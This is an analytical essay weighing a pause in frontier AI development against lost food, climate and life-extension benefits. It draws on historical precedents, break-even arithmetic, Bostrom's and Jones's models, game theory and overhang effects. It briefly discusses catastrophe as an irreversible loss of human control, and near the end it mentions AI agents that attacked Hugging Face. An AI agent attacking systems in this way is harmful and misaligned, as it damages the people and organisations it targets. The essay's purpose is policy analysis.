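Those rules probably did more harm than the pause. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria had to work in a high-security laboratory in Britain, where its samples turned out to be contaminated. The company Genentech avoided the strictest rules by using synthetic DNA and succeeded that year. Human insulin from bacteria reached American patients after regulators approved it in 1982, so any delay was probably short.

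### Harm from acting late

Sales of leaded petrol were also paused, but they resumed too soon. After workers making the lead additive died in 1924, the additive's American manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. The committee had about seven months and mostly examined drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might reveal harm, and sales resumed in 1926. For decades afterwards, the industry paid for most of the research.

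In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead from petrol. Engineers had known since the 1920s that ethanol could do much the same job in an engine, so lead permanently damaged children's brains for a modest benefit.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) kept food cold in refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but governments did not agree on worldwide limits until 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. The hole should close around 2066. Young and colleagues estimated in 2021 that unchecked use of CFCs would have added about 2.5 °C of warming by 2100, so even late limits prevented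 serious harm. People kept their refrigerators because manufacturers found substitutes and poorer countries got extra time and money to switch.

The European Environment Agency has collected cases like these in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. In the second, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed cases of needless regulation and found only four that they considered genuine. This suggests that false alarms are rarer than critics of regulation think. But they excluded many cases as still undecided, and a delay can do harm even when the feared danger is real. For example, closing Germany's reactors seems to have caused deaths, even though nuclear accidents are a real danger.

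### How AI compares

| Case | Intended length | Actual length | Substitutes | Could people undo the feared harm? | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Rice | No set delay | Over 20 years past the expected launch | Supplements and fortified food, which miss many children | Mostly | Better varieties, little about deficient children |
| European GM moratorium | Until new rules existed | About 6 years, then strict rules | Conventional crops | Partly | Large British field trials |
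| German reactors | 3 months | Permanent | Mostly coal and imports | No | A safety review with little influence |
| Recombinant DNA | Until a conference met | About 7 months, then rules | Other experiments | Possibly not | Safer bacteria and tests of the risk |
| Leaded petrol | Until a committee reported | About a year | Ethanol | No | Too little |
| CFCs | Permanent phase-out | Permanent | New refrigerants | Only over decades | Steady monitoring of the ozone layer |

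The German case is most like a law that bans existing AI models, because people lost something they were already using and the loss began at once. A pause on training new models is more like the delay of Golden Rice. The harm from such a delay depends on how soon the new technology would have worked, and enthusiasts tend to be optimistic about that. A pause would also leave people with better substitutes than Germany had, since most proposals would keep narrow systems and current models running.

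Recombinant DNA is the most encouraging precedent for a short pause, but the comparison is imperfect. Biologists could test the dangers they feared on bacteria in a sealed room, whereas tests on today's AI models may not reveal how a much stronger one would behave. The labs training frontier models are also spending heavily to compete with one another, while few companies had money at stake in recombinant DNA in 1974. An AI pause might become permanent, as Germany's three-month moratorium did.

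The feared harm from AI is less certain than the damage from lead or CFCs, for which scientists could identify the mechanism and measure the exposure, but it could also be far larger and impossible to reverse. The benefits are just as hard to compare, because Golden Rice would provide one vitamin and a reactor provides electricity, while future AI models might improve many things at once or do very little for farming and energy.

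Opponents of a pause can cite Golden Rice and Germany, while supporters can cite lead and CFCs. The European Environment Agency mostly chose cases because the harm had become clear, and economists mostly study the losses from delay where the blocked technology looked valuable. Nobody has a complete list of technologies that people wanted to delay, with the outcomes of both delay and haste. Even such a list would be little help in judging the risk of human extinction, because it could not include a technology that had caused it.

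## Weighing the loss against the risk of catastrophe

The fourth premise is that the loss from a pause is greater than the gain in safety. Even on assumptions that strongly favour AI, the loss of food and climate benefits alone exceeds that gain only if a one-year pause would reduce the chance of human extinction by less than about 0.015 percentage points. The best case for speed comes from models that rely mainly on a different hoped-for benefit, that AI will greatly lengthen human life.

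### Break-even arithmetic

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If a pause cuts the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, it saves an expected

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 lives.

"Expected" means averaged over all the ways things could go. The pause saves everybody in one case out of 10,000 and nobody in the rest. Dividing the number of lives lost because of a pause by 8.2 billion therefore gives the break-even risk reduction, which is the fall in catastrophe risk at which the expected number of lives saved equals the number lost.

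This comparison requires an assumption about how many deaths the delay would cause. In the scenario with 500 extra deaths from hunger, a one-year delay also adds 0.135 Gt of emissions. Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes of CO2 emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100 through higher temperatures. The estimate is very uncertain, but at that rate 0.135 Gt would cause about 30,000 deaths. If people would have achieved AI's whole potential without the delay, and all of it needed stronger models, the delay would cause 10,000 deaths from hunger and add 5.4 Gt of emissions, which would cause another 1.2 million deaths.

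For comparison, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year.

| What a one-year delay costs | Deaths | Break-even risk reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A small share of the food and climate gains | 31,000 | 0.0004 |
| All of the food and climate gains | 1.2 million | 0.015 |
| Every death in the world for a year | 62 million | 0.76 |

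The last row shows the most deaths that a one-year pause could fail to prevent, which would be the case if AI were about to abolish death. That scenario has little to do with farms or power grids.

Calculating in money gives similar results. At $190 of damage per tonne, the extra emissions cost about $3 for each person alive in the first case and $125 in the second. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death should pay $3 to avoid a risk of 0.0003 per cent and $125 to avoid a risk of about 0.013 per cent. All these figures leave out the resources that a pause might save, which makes them slightly too favourable to AI.

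### Guesses and tiny probabilities

These thresholds are low compared with most published estimates of the risk. In the AI Futures Project's example, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if development runs at full speed. Gan also cites a 25 per cent estimate for an AI takeover by 2100, from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk is 5 per cent, a one-year pause needs to remove only 1/330 of that risk to offset the loss of all the food and climate gains.

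But all these probabilities are guesses. They also describe the total risk, while the calculation depends on how much a particular pause would change that risk. Nobody has measured that.

A second objection is that multiplying by 8.2 billion lets a minute probability outweigh almost anything. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who worries a great deal about AI, partly shares this concern. In *Full speed ahead!*, he recalls an older claim by Bostrom that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than a hundred million lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he was "extremely uneasy" about politicians using this claim literally to guide policy.

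The objection is strong against someone who thinks AI is almost certainly safe and wants a pause just in case, but much weaker against someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent and a pause would remove a tenth of it. That reduction is half a percentage point, and people take risks of that size seriously elsewhere. In Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones says that even a 1 per cent chance would justify "economically large and meaningful" action.

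A pause could also raise the risk of catastrophe, for instance by handing the lead to a less careful developer. An increase of just 0.0004 points would do as much harm as the smaller food and climate loss. So for anyone who thinks a pause would noticeably change the risk, the direction of that change matters far more than the food and climate loss.

For a sceptic who puts the risk at zero, a pause is a pure loss because there is no risk for it to remove. But if the total risk is 0.1 per cent, the pause has to remove about 0.4 per cent of that risk to make up for the smaller loss, or 15 per cent to make up for the larger one. To be sure that the smaller loss outweighs the benefit of a pause, however well the pause works, a sceptic has to put the total risk below about one in 260,000.

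### Bostrom's 97 per cent

In Bostrom's model, by contrast, even a high risk can be worth taking. The model counts only the interests of people alive now and starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it.

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. A constant risk of that size gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases average life expectancy as long as

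(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

The same formula works for food and climate alone. Suppose that better harvests, cheaper energy and a cooler planet would add one year to the average life. The threshold is then

1 − 40 ÷ 41 ≈ 2.4 per cent.

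One year is a generous assumption. Preventing 10,000 deaths from hunger every year for 40 years, at 60 years of life each, would add about one day of life per living person. Saving 5.4 Gt every year for 40 years would prevent about 49 million deaths at Bressler's rate. If each person saved lived another 20 years, that would add about six weeks per living person. Better food and cheaper energy can also improve lives without lengthening them, which Bostrom's full formula allows for. If life were 2 per cent better as well as a year longer, the threshold would rise to 4.4 per cent.

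However, the figures of 97 and 2.4 per cent both come from comparing launching now with never launching, so they overstate the case against a temporary pause. Someone who waits a year for an improvement that would add one year of life over 40 years loses about a fortieth of that benefit, or nine days. A one-year pause would therefore break even if it cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points (a fortieth of 2.4), or possibly less.

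### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows a delay. People die at a rate *m*₀ before the launch and a lower rate *m*₁ after it, while safety research reduces the risk of the launch by a constant proportion each year. If *r* is that rate of reduction, expressed as a continuous rate, Bostrom's solution implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

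A bigger medical benefit raises this level, so people should accept more risk to get it sooner. Faster safety research lowers it, because each month of waiting then removes more risk. With Bostrom's life expectancies and safety progress of 10 per cent a year (*r* = 0.105), the level is 18.6 per cent. Replacing his life expectancy of 1,400 years with 41 years reduces the level to 0.47 per cent.

| Risk if launched now | Risk removed each year | Best delay if life expectancy becomes 1,400 years | Best delay if it becomes 41 years |
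|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | None | 7 years |
| 5% | 10% | None | 22 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 36 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 8 years |

The last column applies Bostrom's formula to a hypothetical superintelligence that helps with crops and power grids but hardly at all with medicine. The resulting delays show how much of Bostrom's case for speed comes from life extension. They are not a forecast of the best delay, because nobody expects a superintelligence like this. Someone who opposes a pause because of food and climate cannot use the 97 per cent figure to support that position.

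The best delay also depends on other assumptions. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, distant centuries lose most of their value. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this lengthens the delay in the third row from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best delay drops to zero again, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

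Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. Before a system is capable enough to launch, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it to help, so they should learn fastest in the first few months. Bostrom's scenarios assume that the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best pause once the system exists ranges from zero to 1.3 years, and in five of the eight scenarios it is under four months.

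The model therefore favours a short pause late in development over a long one early. Amodei reasons similarly in his view that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 but makes sense now. A moratorium of several decades is best in the model only if the risk starts very high and falls slowly, or if people care much less about distant years. Bostrom also lists many ways a real pause could backfire, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

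### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks a similar question about economic growth. He supposes that each year of using an advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption. On these assumptions, another year of AI is worth the risk, because six is below the growth rate divided by the risk (10 ÷ 1 = 10).

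As people get richer, they have more to lose and less to gain from further growth, so the multiple rises and at some point they should stop. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- If every doubling of consumption is worth the same to people (logarithmic utility), they should continue for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and they accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.
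- If extra consumption loses value faster, as Jones thinks more realistic, they should stop after about four and a half years. Consumption rises by 57 per cent, at a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so people should never start. The decision is hard to base on the model alone because doubling one made-up number changes it so much.

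In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Under the less optimistic view of consumption, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for growth of 10 per cent a year instead of 2. Even infinite consumption would raise that only to 7.1 per cent, since there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29 per cent, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

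This matters for food and energy, because most of their benefits are a form of consumption. Cheaper electricity makes people richer. Food does prevent deaths among the very hungry, but the trials of farm forecasts mostly found higher profits and lower costs. Suppose AI's help in these fields raised growth from 2 to 2.1 per cent a year for good. (The increase is invented.) With Jones's other assumptions, welfare at a growth rate *g* is proportional to

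*W*(*g*) = 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + *g*),

and the highest acceptable risk is

1 − *W*(0.02) ÷ *W*(0.021) = 1 − 325 ÷ 325.61 ≈ 0.19 per cent.

Like Bostrom's first model, this one compares using AI with never using it, so the risk worth accepting to avoid a short delay would be much smaller.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates what safety is worth in money. American agencies value a life at around $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year, and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs.

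The climate damage from a one-year delay equals between about 0.02 and 0.9 per cent of one year's world output, depending on whether the delay adds 0.135 or 5.4 Gt of emissions. A pause that reduced the risk as effectively as the spending does in a typical run would easily justify that loss. But in a third of the runs the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little, and a pause could fail for the same reasons. Safety research might also achieve the same reduction without any delay, and then there would be no reason to give up the food and climate benefits.

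### Do the poor and the sick gain most from speed?

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and many would die before a safer one. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster. Jones similarly concludes that people with very low incomes have more to gain from growth, and so more reason to accept the risk.

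If this is right, a pause that looks sensible to a healthy person in California could be bad for a hungry person in Chad. This is the best moral argument against a pause, but it applies less well to food and climate than to medicine. A hungry family needs help this season, and could get much of it from forecasts and advice that already exist. Cuts in emissions mostly benefit people decades from now, so a sick 80-year-old gains almost nothing from cuts made a year sooner. The argument also depends on the benefits of stronger AI reaching the poor quickly, and those of earlier technologies often did not.

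Häggström thinks most people would reject outright a gamble between living to 1,000 and dying in an AI catastrophe, even if the risk of dying were only 1 per cent. He offers no survey, but this seems likely, and Bostrom's model mostly leaves out preferences about anything other than how long and how well people live. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

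That standard is hard to apply evenly, because nobody plans to ask the world's farmers whether they consent to a pause either. But people could vote to end a pause, while extinction would be irreversible. The entrepreneurs designing AI are also the ones making the decision, and Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that they may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

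### A fall from 75 to 8 per cent

Break-even figures measure how much a pause must improve safety to justify its losses. Gan uses a model of a hypothetical frontier company to try to estimate how much a pause would improve safety. The model covers the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control.

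Under one pacing rule, the company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original path a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so the capability research that would have needed half the company's computing power a year earlier now needs only an eighth, and the company uses the rest for more safety research. Even if the safety research is about 30 per cent less productive than Gan assumes in the central case, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent.

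Under this rule, customers get no service for 30 months, until development is complete and normal service resumes. Over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value of the company's services. A farm adviser whose chatbot runs on the company's model would have to find another provider or do without, so the rule is much harsher on users than a pause that leaves existing models running. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central assumption, a milder version with seven and a half months of safety work also leaves a risk of 8 per cent, but customers lose only 4.1 per cent of the value.

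The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which also proposed some of the rules. The group supplied the 18 months and the 75 per cent, and judged that regulation could cut the risk to about 40 per cent. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the 40 per cent figure, and says that the scenario's numbers are not estimates. The fall from 75 to 8 per cent therefore shows what would follow if the forecasters were right about the danger and roughly right about the research, and is not independent evidence that pacing works.

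The reduction in risk would still be large if the starting risk were much lower. If full speed carried a risk of 5 per cent, the same rule would cut it to about 0.3 per cent, a reduction about 300 times the 0.015 points in the break-even table. The weak point is the assumption that safety research is productive. If it produced nothing, one of the slower rules would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer with dangerous models and gain no protection.

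### The value of waiting to learn

A pause can be worthwhile even if it makes no system safer, as long as people learn during it which systems are dangerous. This is because developers who wait can still launch a system later, but they can't undo an extinction. Wesseler and Zilberman's model of the Golden Rice delay is based on the same reasoning. Jones notes a similar result by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best when its harms are hard to reverse.

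Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the next generation of AI would kill everyone, and that tests during a one-year pause have a 10 per cent chance of revealing this in time. (Both figures are invented.) The pause then reduces the risk by

1% × 10% = 0.1 percentage points,

or 8.2 million expected lives, about seven times the larger food and climate loss. If the tests had only one chance in a thousand of finding the problem, the pause would save an expected 82,000 lives. That is more than the smaller loss of 31,000 but far less than the larger one of 1.2 million.

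Bostrom adds tests of this kind to the model with several phases. The true risk is unknown, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk at the time. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait by a year and a half and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk. Test results can therefore justify ending a pause as well as starting one, and a ban of fixed length does not allow for this.

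The calculation above gives zero if companies would launch the system whatever the tests showed, because information is useful only if somebody acts on it. People also learn some things only by using a technology, such as whether a chatbot gives farmers bad advice, and a pause that stopped this use would slow that learning. Waiting also does some irreversible harm, through deaths from hunger and lost species, although on a far smaller scale than human extinction.

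### If future generations count

The break-even figures give no weight to people who would be born later if humanity survives. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately and says a study of their interests might never get done. Häggström finds the omission odd, because Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that the far future matters. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

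Including future people lowers the break-even risk reduction. Suppose ten more generations of 8.2 billion people would live if humanity survives. Extinction would then take eleven times as many lives, and the break-even reduction for the larger food and climate loss would fall from 0.015 points to about 0.0014. The loss would also rise a little, since warming harms people born after 2100 too. Counting only people alive today would make the loss smaller, because many of those the extra warming would kill by 2100 have not been born yet.

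Concern for future people also affects how one judges extinction. Bostrom's and Jones's models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference. If 10 per cent of people die, the survivors can have children and rebuild, which is impossible if everyone dies.

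Matthew Barnett and others argue that the interests of possible future people should not outweigh those of people alive today. This disagreement matters for medicine, where a delay could lead to tens of millions of deaths among people now living. It makes little difference for food and climate, because even if only existing people count, a pause would need to reduce the risk of catastrophe only very slightly to make up for the lost benefits.

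Caring more about the future does not always favour caution. In Jones's 2023 model, if AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk of catastrophe towards zero. If AI also permanently halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer. But a one-year pause would delay that improvement by a year, and later generations would still get it.

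## When a pause would fail to reduce risk

If a pause does not improve safety, even a small loss of food or climate benefits makes it harmful. A pause could fail to improve safety because developers elsewhere carry on, progress jumps when the pause ends, or researchers learn nothing useful in the meantime. This failure is most likely when a company or country pauses alone. An international agreement would prevent some of these failures but could be hard to end.

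Critics of the first open letter described most of these mechanisms in 2023. Bostrom also warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good".

A pause that fails may also sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits than one that works. If Chinese companies released the kind of models that American companies had to stop training, a seed company in Kenya could use the Chinese ones, and the pause would remove only a small fraction *f* of AI's benefits. The worst outcome for food and climate would be a pause that held back civilian AI everywhere while dangerous work continued in secret.

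### Work that moves elsewhere

A national pause binds only developers in that country. Researchers can move abroad, and the least cautious have the most reason to. Other governments might welcome them and their investors in order to catch up. If the developers who then take the lead take fewer precautions than the previous leaders, the pause raises the risk of catastrophe.

Governments might also exempt national security work from a pause. Bostrom lists this as one way a pause could backfire, because it could shift AI work from civilian companies to military programmes, where it would be more secret and more focused on destructive uses.

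The smaller the lead, the sooner a rival could overtake. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-month American pause could erase most of that lead, and a pause of several years would almost certainly erase it. But China might slow down too. One commenter on the post thinks that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because American ones have made it harder to copy their models' abilities. If so, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress.

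According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's answer to the worry about China is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown he wants. He hopes an immediate American pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious, so that the two could negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

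### Checking that others have stopped

An agreement is worth little if the parties can cheat unnoticed. Verdict, a business technology site, quotes Anthropic's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

Supporters of a treaty reply that the largest training runs are still hard to hide. They need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Governments can look for such sites in satellite images and power records, compare what they find with chip sales, and send inspectors. These checks can miss some violations as long as they catch a large one before it changes who is ahead.

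This reply is convincing for today's biggest data centres and less so for small ones. It will also weaken as better methods reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, so a pause that depends on verification becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than inspection. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to agree. The Council calls this an extremely complex arms control process.

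### Would states choose to stop?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that certain conditions must hold for each state to gain by racing whatever its rival does. Many critics assume that states always gain this way.

In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If the first state to get there keeps control, it receives a payoff of 1 and its rival receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both receive −*C*. The chance of losing control is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Racing against a state that pauses also improves the odds of getting there first.

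If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 ÷ *σ*)) × *L* − 1.

Here *L* is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and *σ* is the uncertainty about who would win. For evenly matched states (*L* = 0.5) with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.6. So neither state wants to break a mutual pause if both governments think a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

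That doesn't guarantee a pause, because a state that expects its rival to race may still prefer to race too. *C* must reach about 8.9 before each state would pause regardless of what the other did. Between those values, it is stable for both states to pause or for both to race, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

| Evenly matched states | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least | Each pauses whatever the other does if *C* is at least |
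|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7), *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A clear lead changes the result. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, and the other values are the same as in the first row. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If *C* is above 3.6, both pause.

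Human extinction seems far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so on these numbers both governments should stop. But they also have to believe that racing carries a 15 per cent risk. If they thought the risk was 1 per cent, and racing gave the same advantage in speed, the 1.6 would rise to about 38.

The model also assumes that a pause works. If both states pause, one still develops superintelligence and always keeps control of it, so "pausing" in the model means slow and perfectly safe development. The result therefore suggests that governments could want an effective pause, but it cannot show that a real pause would be effective. Roussel and colleagues add that a pause would probably be less stable with more than two competitors.

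Roussel and colleagues cite a rise in concern since 2023 as evidence that governments are moving towards the condition for stopping. More than 30,000 people signed the open letter, 61 per cent of Americans in one poll thought AI threatened humanity, and 28 countries signed a declaration at the first AI safety summit. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the new government institutes that test models.

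This is good evidence that people worry more, but weaker evidence about *C*, which compares a catastrophe with the value of winning. Governments may also have come to value winning more. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Most of the other evidence concerns Western opinion and policy, while in the model both rivals must be afraid. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter. More recently, the United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline would do much less than a moratorium, but it could help build the trust needed in the middle range of the model.

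### What one company's delay achieves

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay has an effect of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is still small, partly because only the pretraining run is delayed while Anthropic's other research continues.

A shorter wait repeated many times would have more effect. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into better models. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

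*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reaches similar results using the same project's model, so it is not an independent check. It finds that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

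Anthropic argues that if one laboratory paused alone, it would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation that is needed (Quartz, 2026). The company also warns that such a pause could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going (Arab News, *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*). Anthropic has a financial interest in this view because it earns money from frontier models, but the view may still be right.

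A comment on StanislavKrym's post puts illustrative numbers on the choice. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if it develops the technology quickly itself, and 60 per cent if a competitor does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. However, a dramatic stop might persuade other companies and governments to slow down too. If a general slowdown would raise the chance of success to 90 per cent (an invented figure), and stopping has a probability *p* of causing one, the company should stop when

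0.9 × *p* + 0.6 × (1 − *p*) > 0.8,

or when *p* is above two-thirds. Few people would put the chance that high today, though it might be higher after a serious accident.

A company acting alone can still make its own next model safer. Anthropic says it delayed the run mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to copy it. The delay could reduce risk even if no one else slowed down. Another commenter on the post points out that outsiders may find it hard to tell a real delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. The independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to tell the difference.

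Such a short delay would do little harm. If useful capabilities also arrive two and a half days late, the smaller estimate of food and climate losses falls from 31,000 deaths for a full year's delay to about 210. The delay would offset those deaths if it cut the risk of extinction by one in 40 million.

### A jump when the pause ends

Chips and training methods can go on improving while large training runs stop. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did for graphics chips between 2006 and 2021, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year. After a two-year pause, a company with its old budget could train a model as if it had

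2^(2 ÷ 2.5) × 3² ≈ 16

times its old computing power. Without the pause, companies would have made these gains over two years, and safety researchers could have examined the models in between. After it, a company might make the whole jump in one training run.

This possibility, often called an overhang, affects how people design slowdowns. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that would make companies test a new model for a fixed period before using it in their own work. The rule would not make them wait to train the next model, partly because delaying training lets improvements in algorithms pile up.

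The calculation probably overstates how far AI would jump after a pause. Researchers find better methods partly by trying them in large training runs, so a pause would also slow the discovery of new methods. Some proposals would restrict chips and research into methods as well. Even after a jump, AI would be no more advanced than it would have been without the pause.

Regulators could also raise the limit gradually. A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, so they could allow one doubling every three months and require tests after each. Lifting the pause would then take a year, and the slower return would recover fewer of the benefits for food and climate.

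### Safety research without stronger models

Engineers usually make a technology safer by building it, finding the faults and fixing them. Critics argued in 2023 that a pause would interrupt this process, because researchers could study only GPT-4 and weaker models, which already behaved fairly well. They pointed out that before 2020, AI safety researchers had no general model to test and relied mostly on theory, much of which later proved of little use.

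This objection is weaker now, because existing models misbehave in ways worth studying. Amodei thinks more capable agents that were no better aligned than those that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage. Researchers could spend a long time learning why those agents behaved as they did and testing ways to prevent such behavior.

Existing models can also do some of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how far each method closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of AI agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. People still chose the problem and decided how to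 score the answers.

However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which is a small example of the critics' point. Researchers would probably learn a lot early in a pause and less later, as they ran out of new things to find in the same models.

### Too early, too late or for good

If the world had paused in 2023 and nothing alarming had happened, many people might have decided that the danger was imaginary. Governments would then have found it harder to call a second pause when they needed one. Bostrom argues instead for a short pause late in AI's development.

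Governments that wait for the right moment to pause AI research can easily miss it. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, if governments needed a year to negotiate after the first clear warning, AI would be completing tasks eight times as long by the time the pause began.

One option is to prepare for a pause well before starting it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They say that every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory says that a badly implemented slowdown could make things worse.

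Some opponents worry that a pause would never end. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an indefinite worldwide pause would need an authority strong enough to stop everyone, and that it could become a lasting tyranny. The danger is greater in a long pause because a desktop computer might one day be able to train a dangerous model. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres requires little power over ordinary people, but inspecting desktop computers would mean watching far more of daily life.

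A permanent pause would also give up whatever protection advanced AI could provide against other dangers, such as engineered diseases. If those dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year that safe AI would remove (an invented figure), a 50-year pause adds

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent.

That would cancel nearly all the gain from avoiding a 5 per cent risk from AI.

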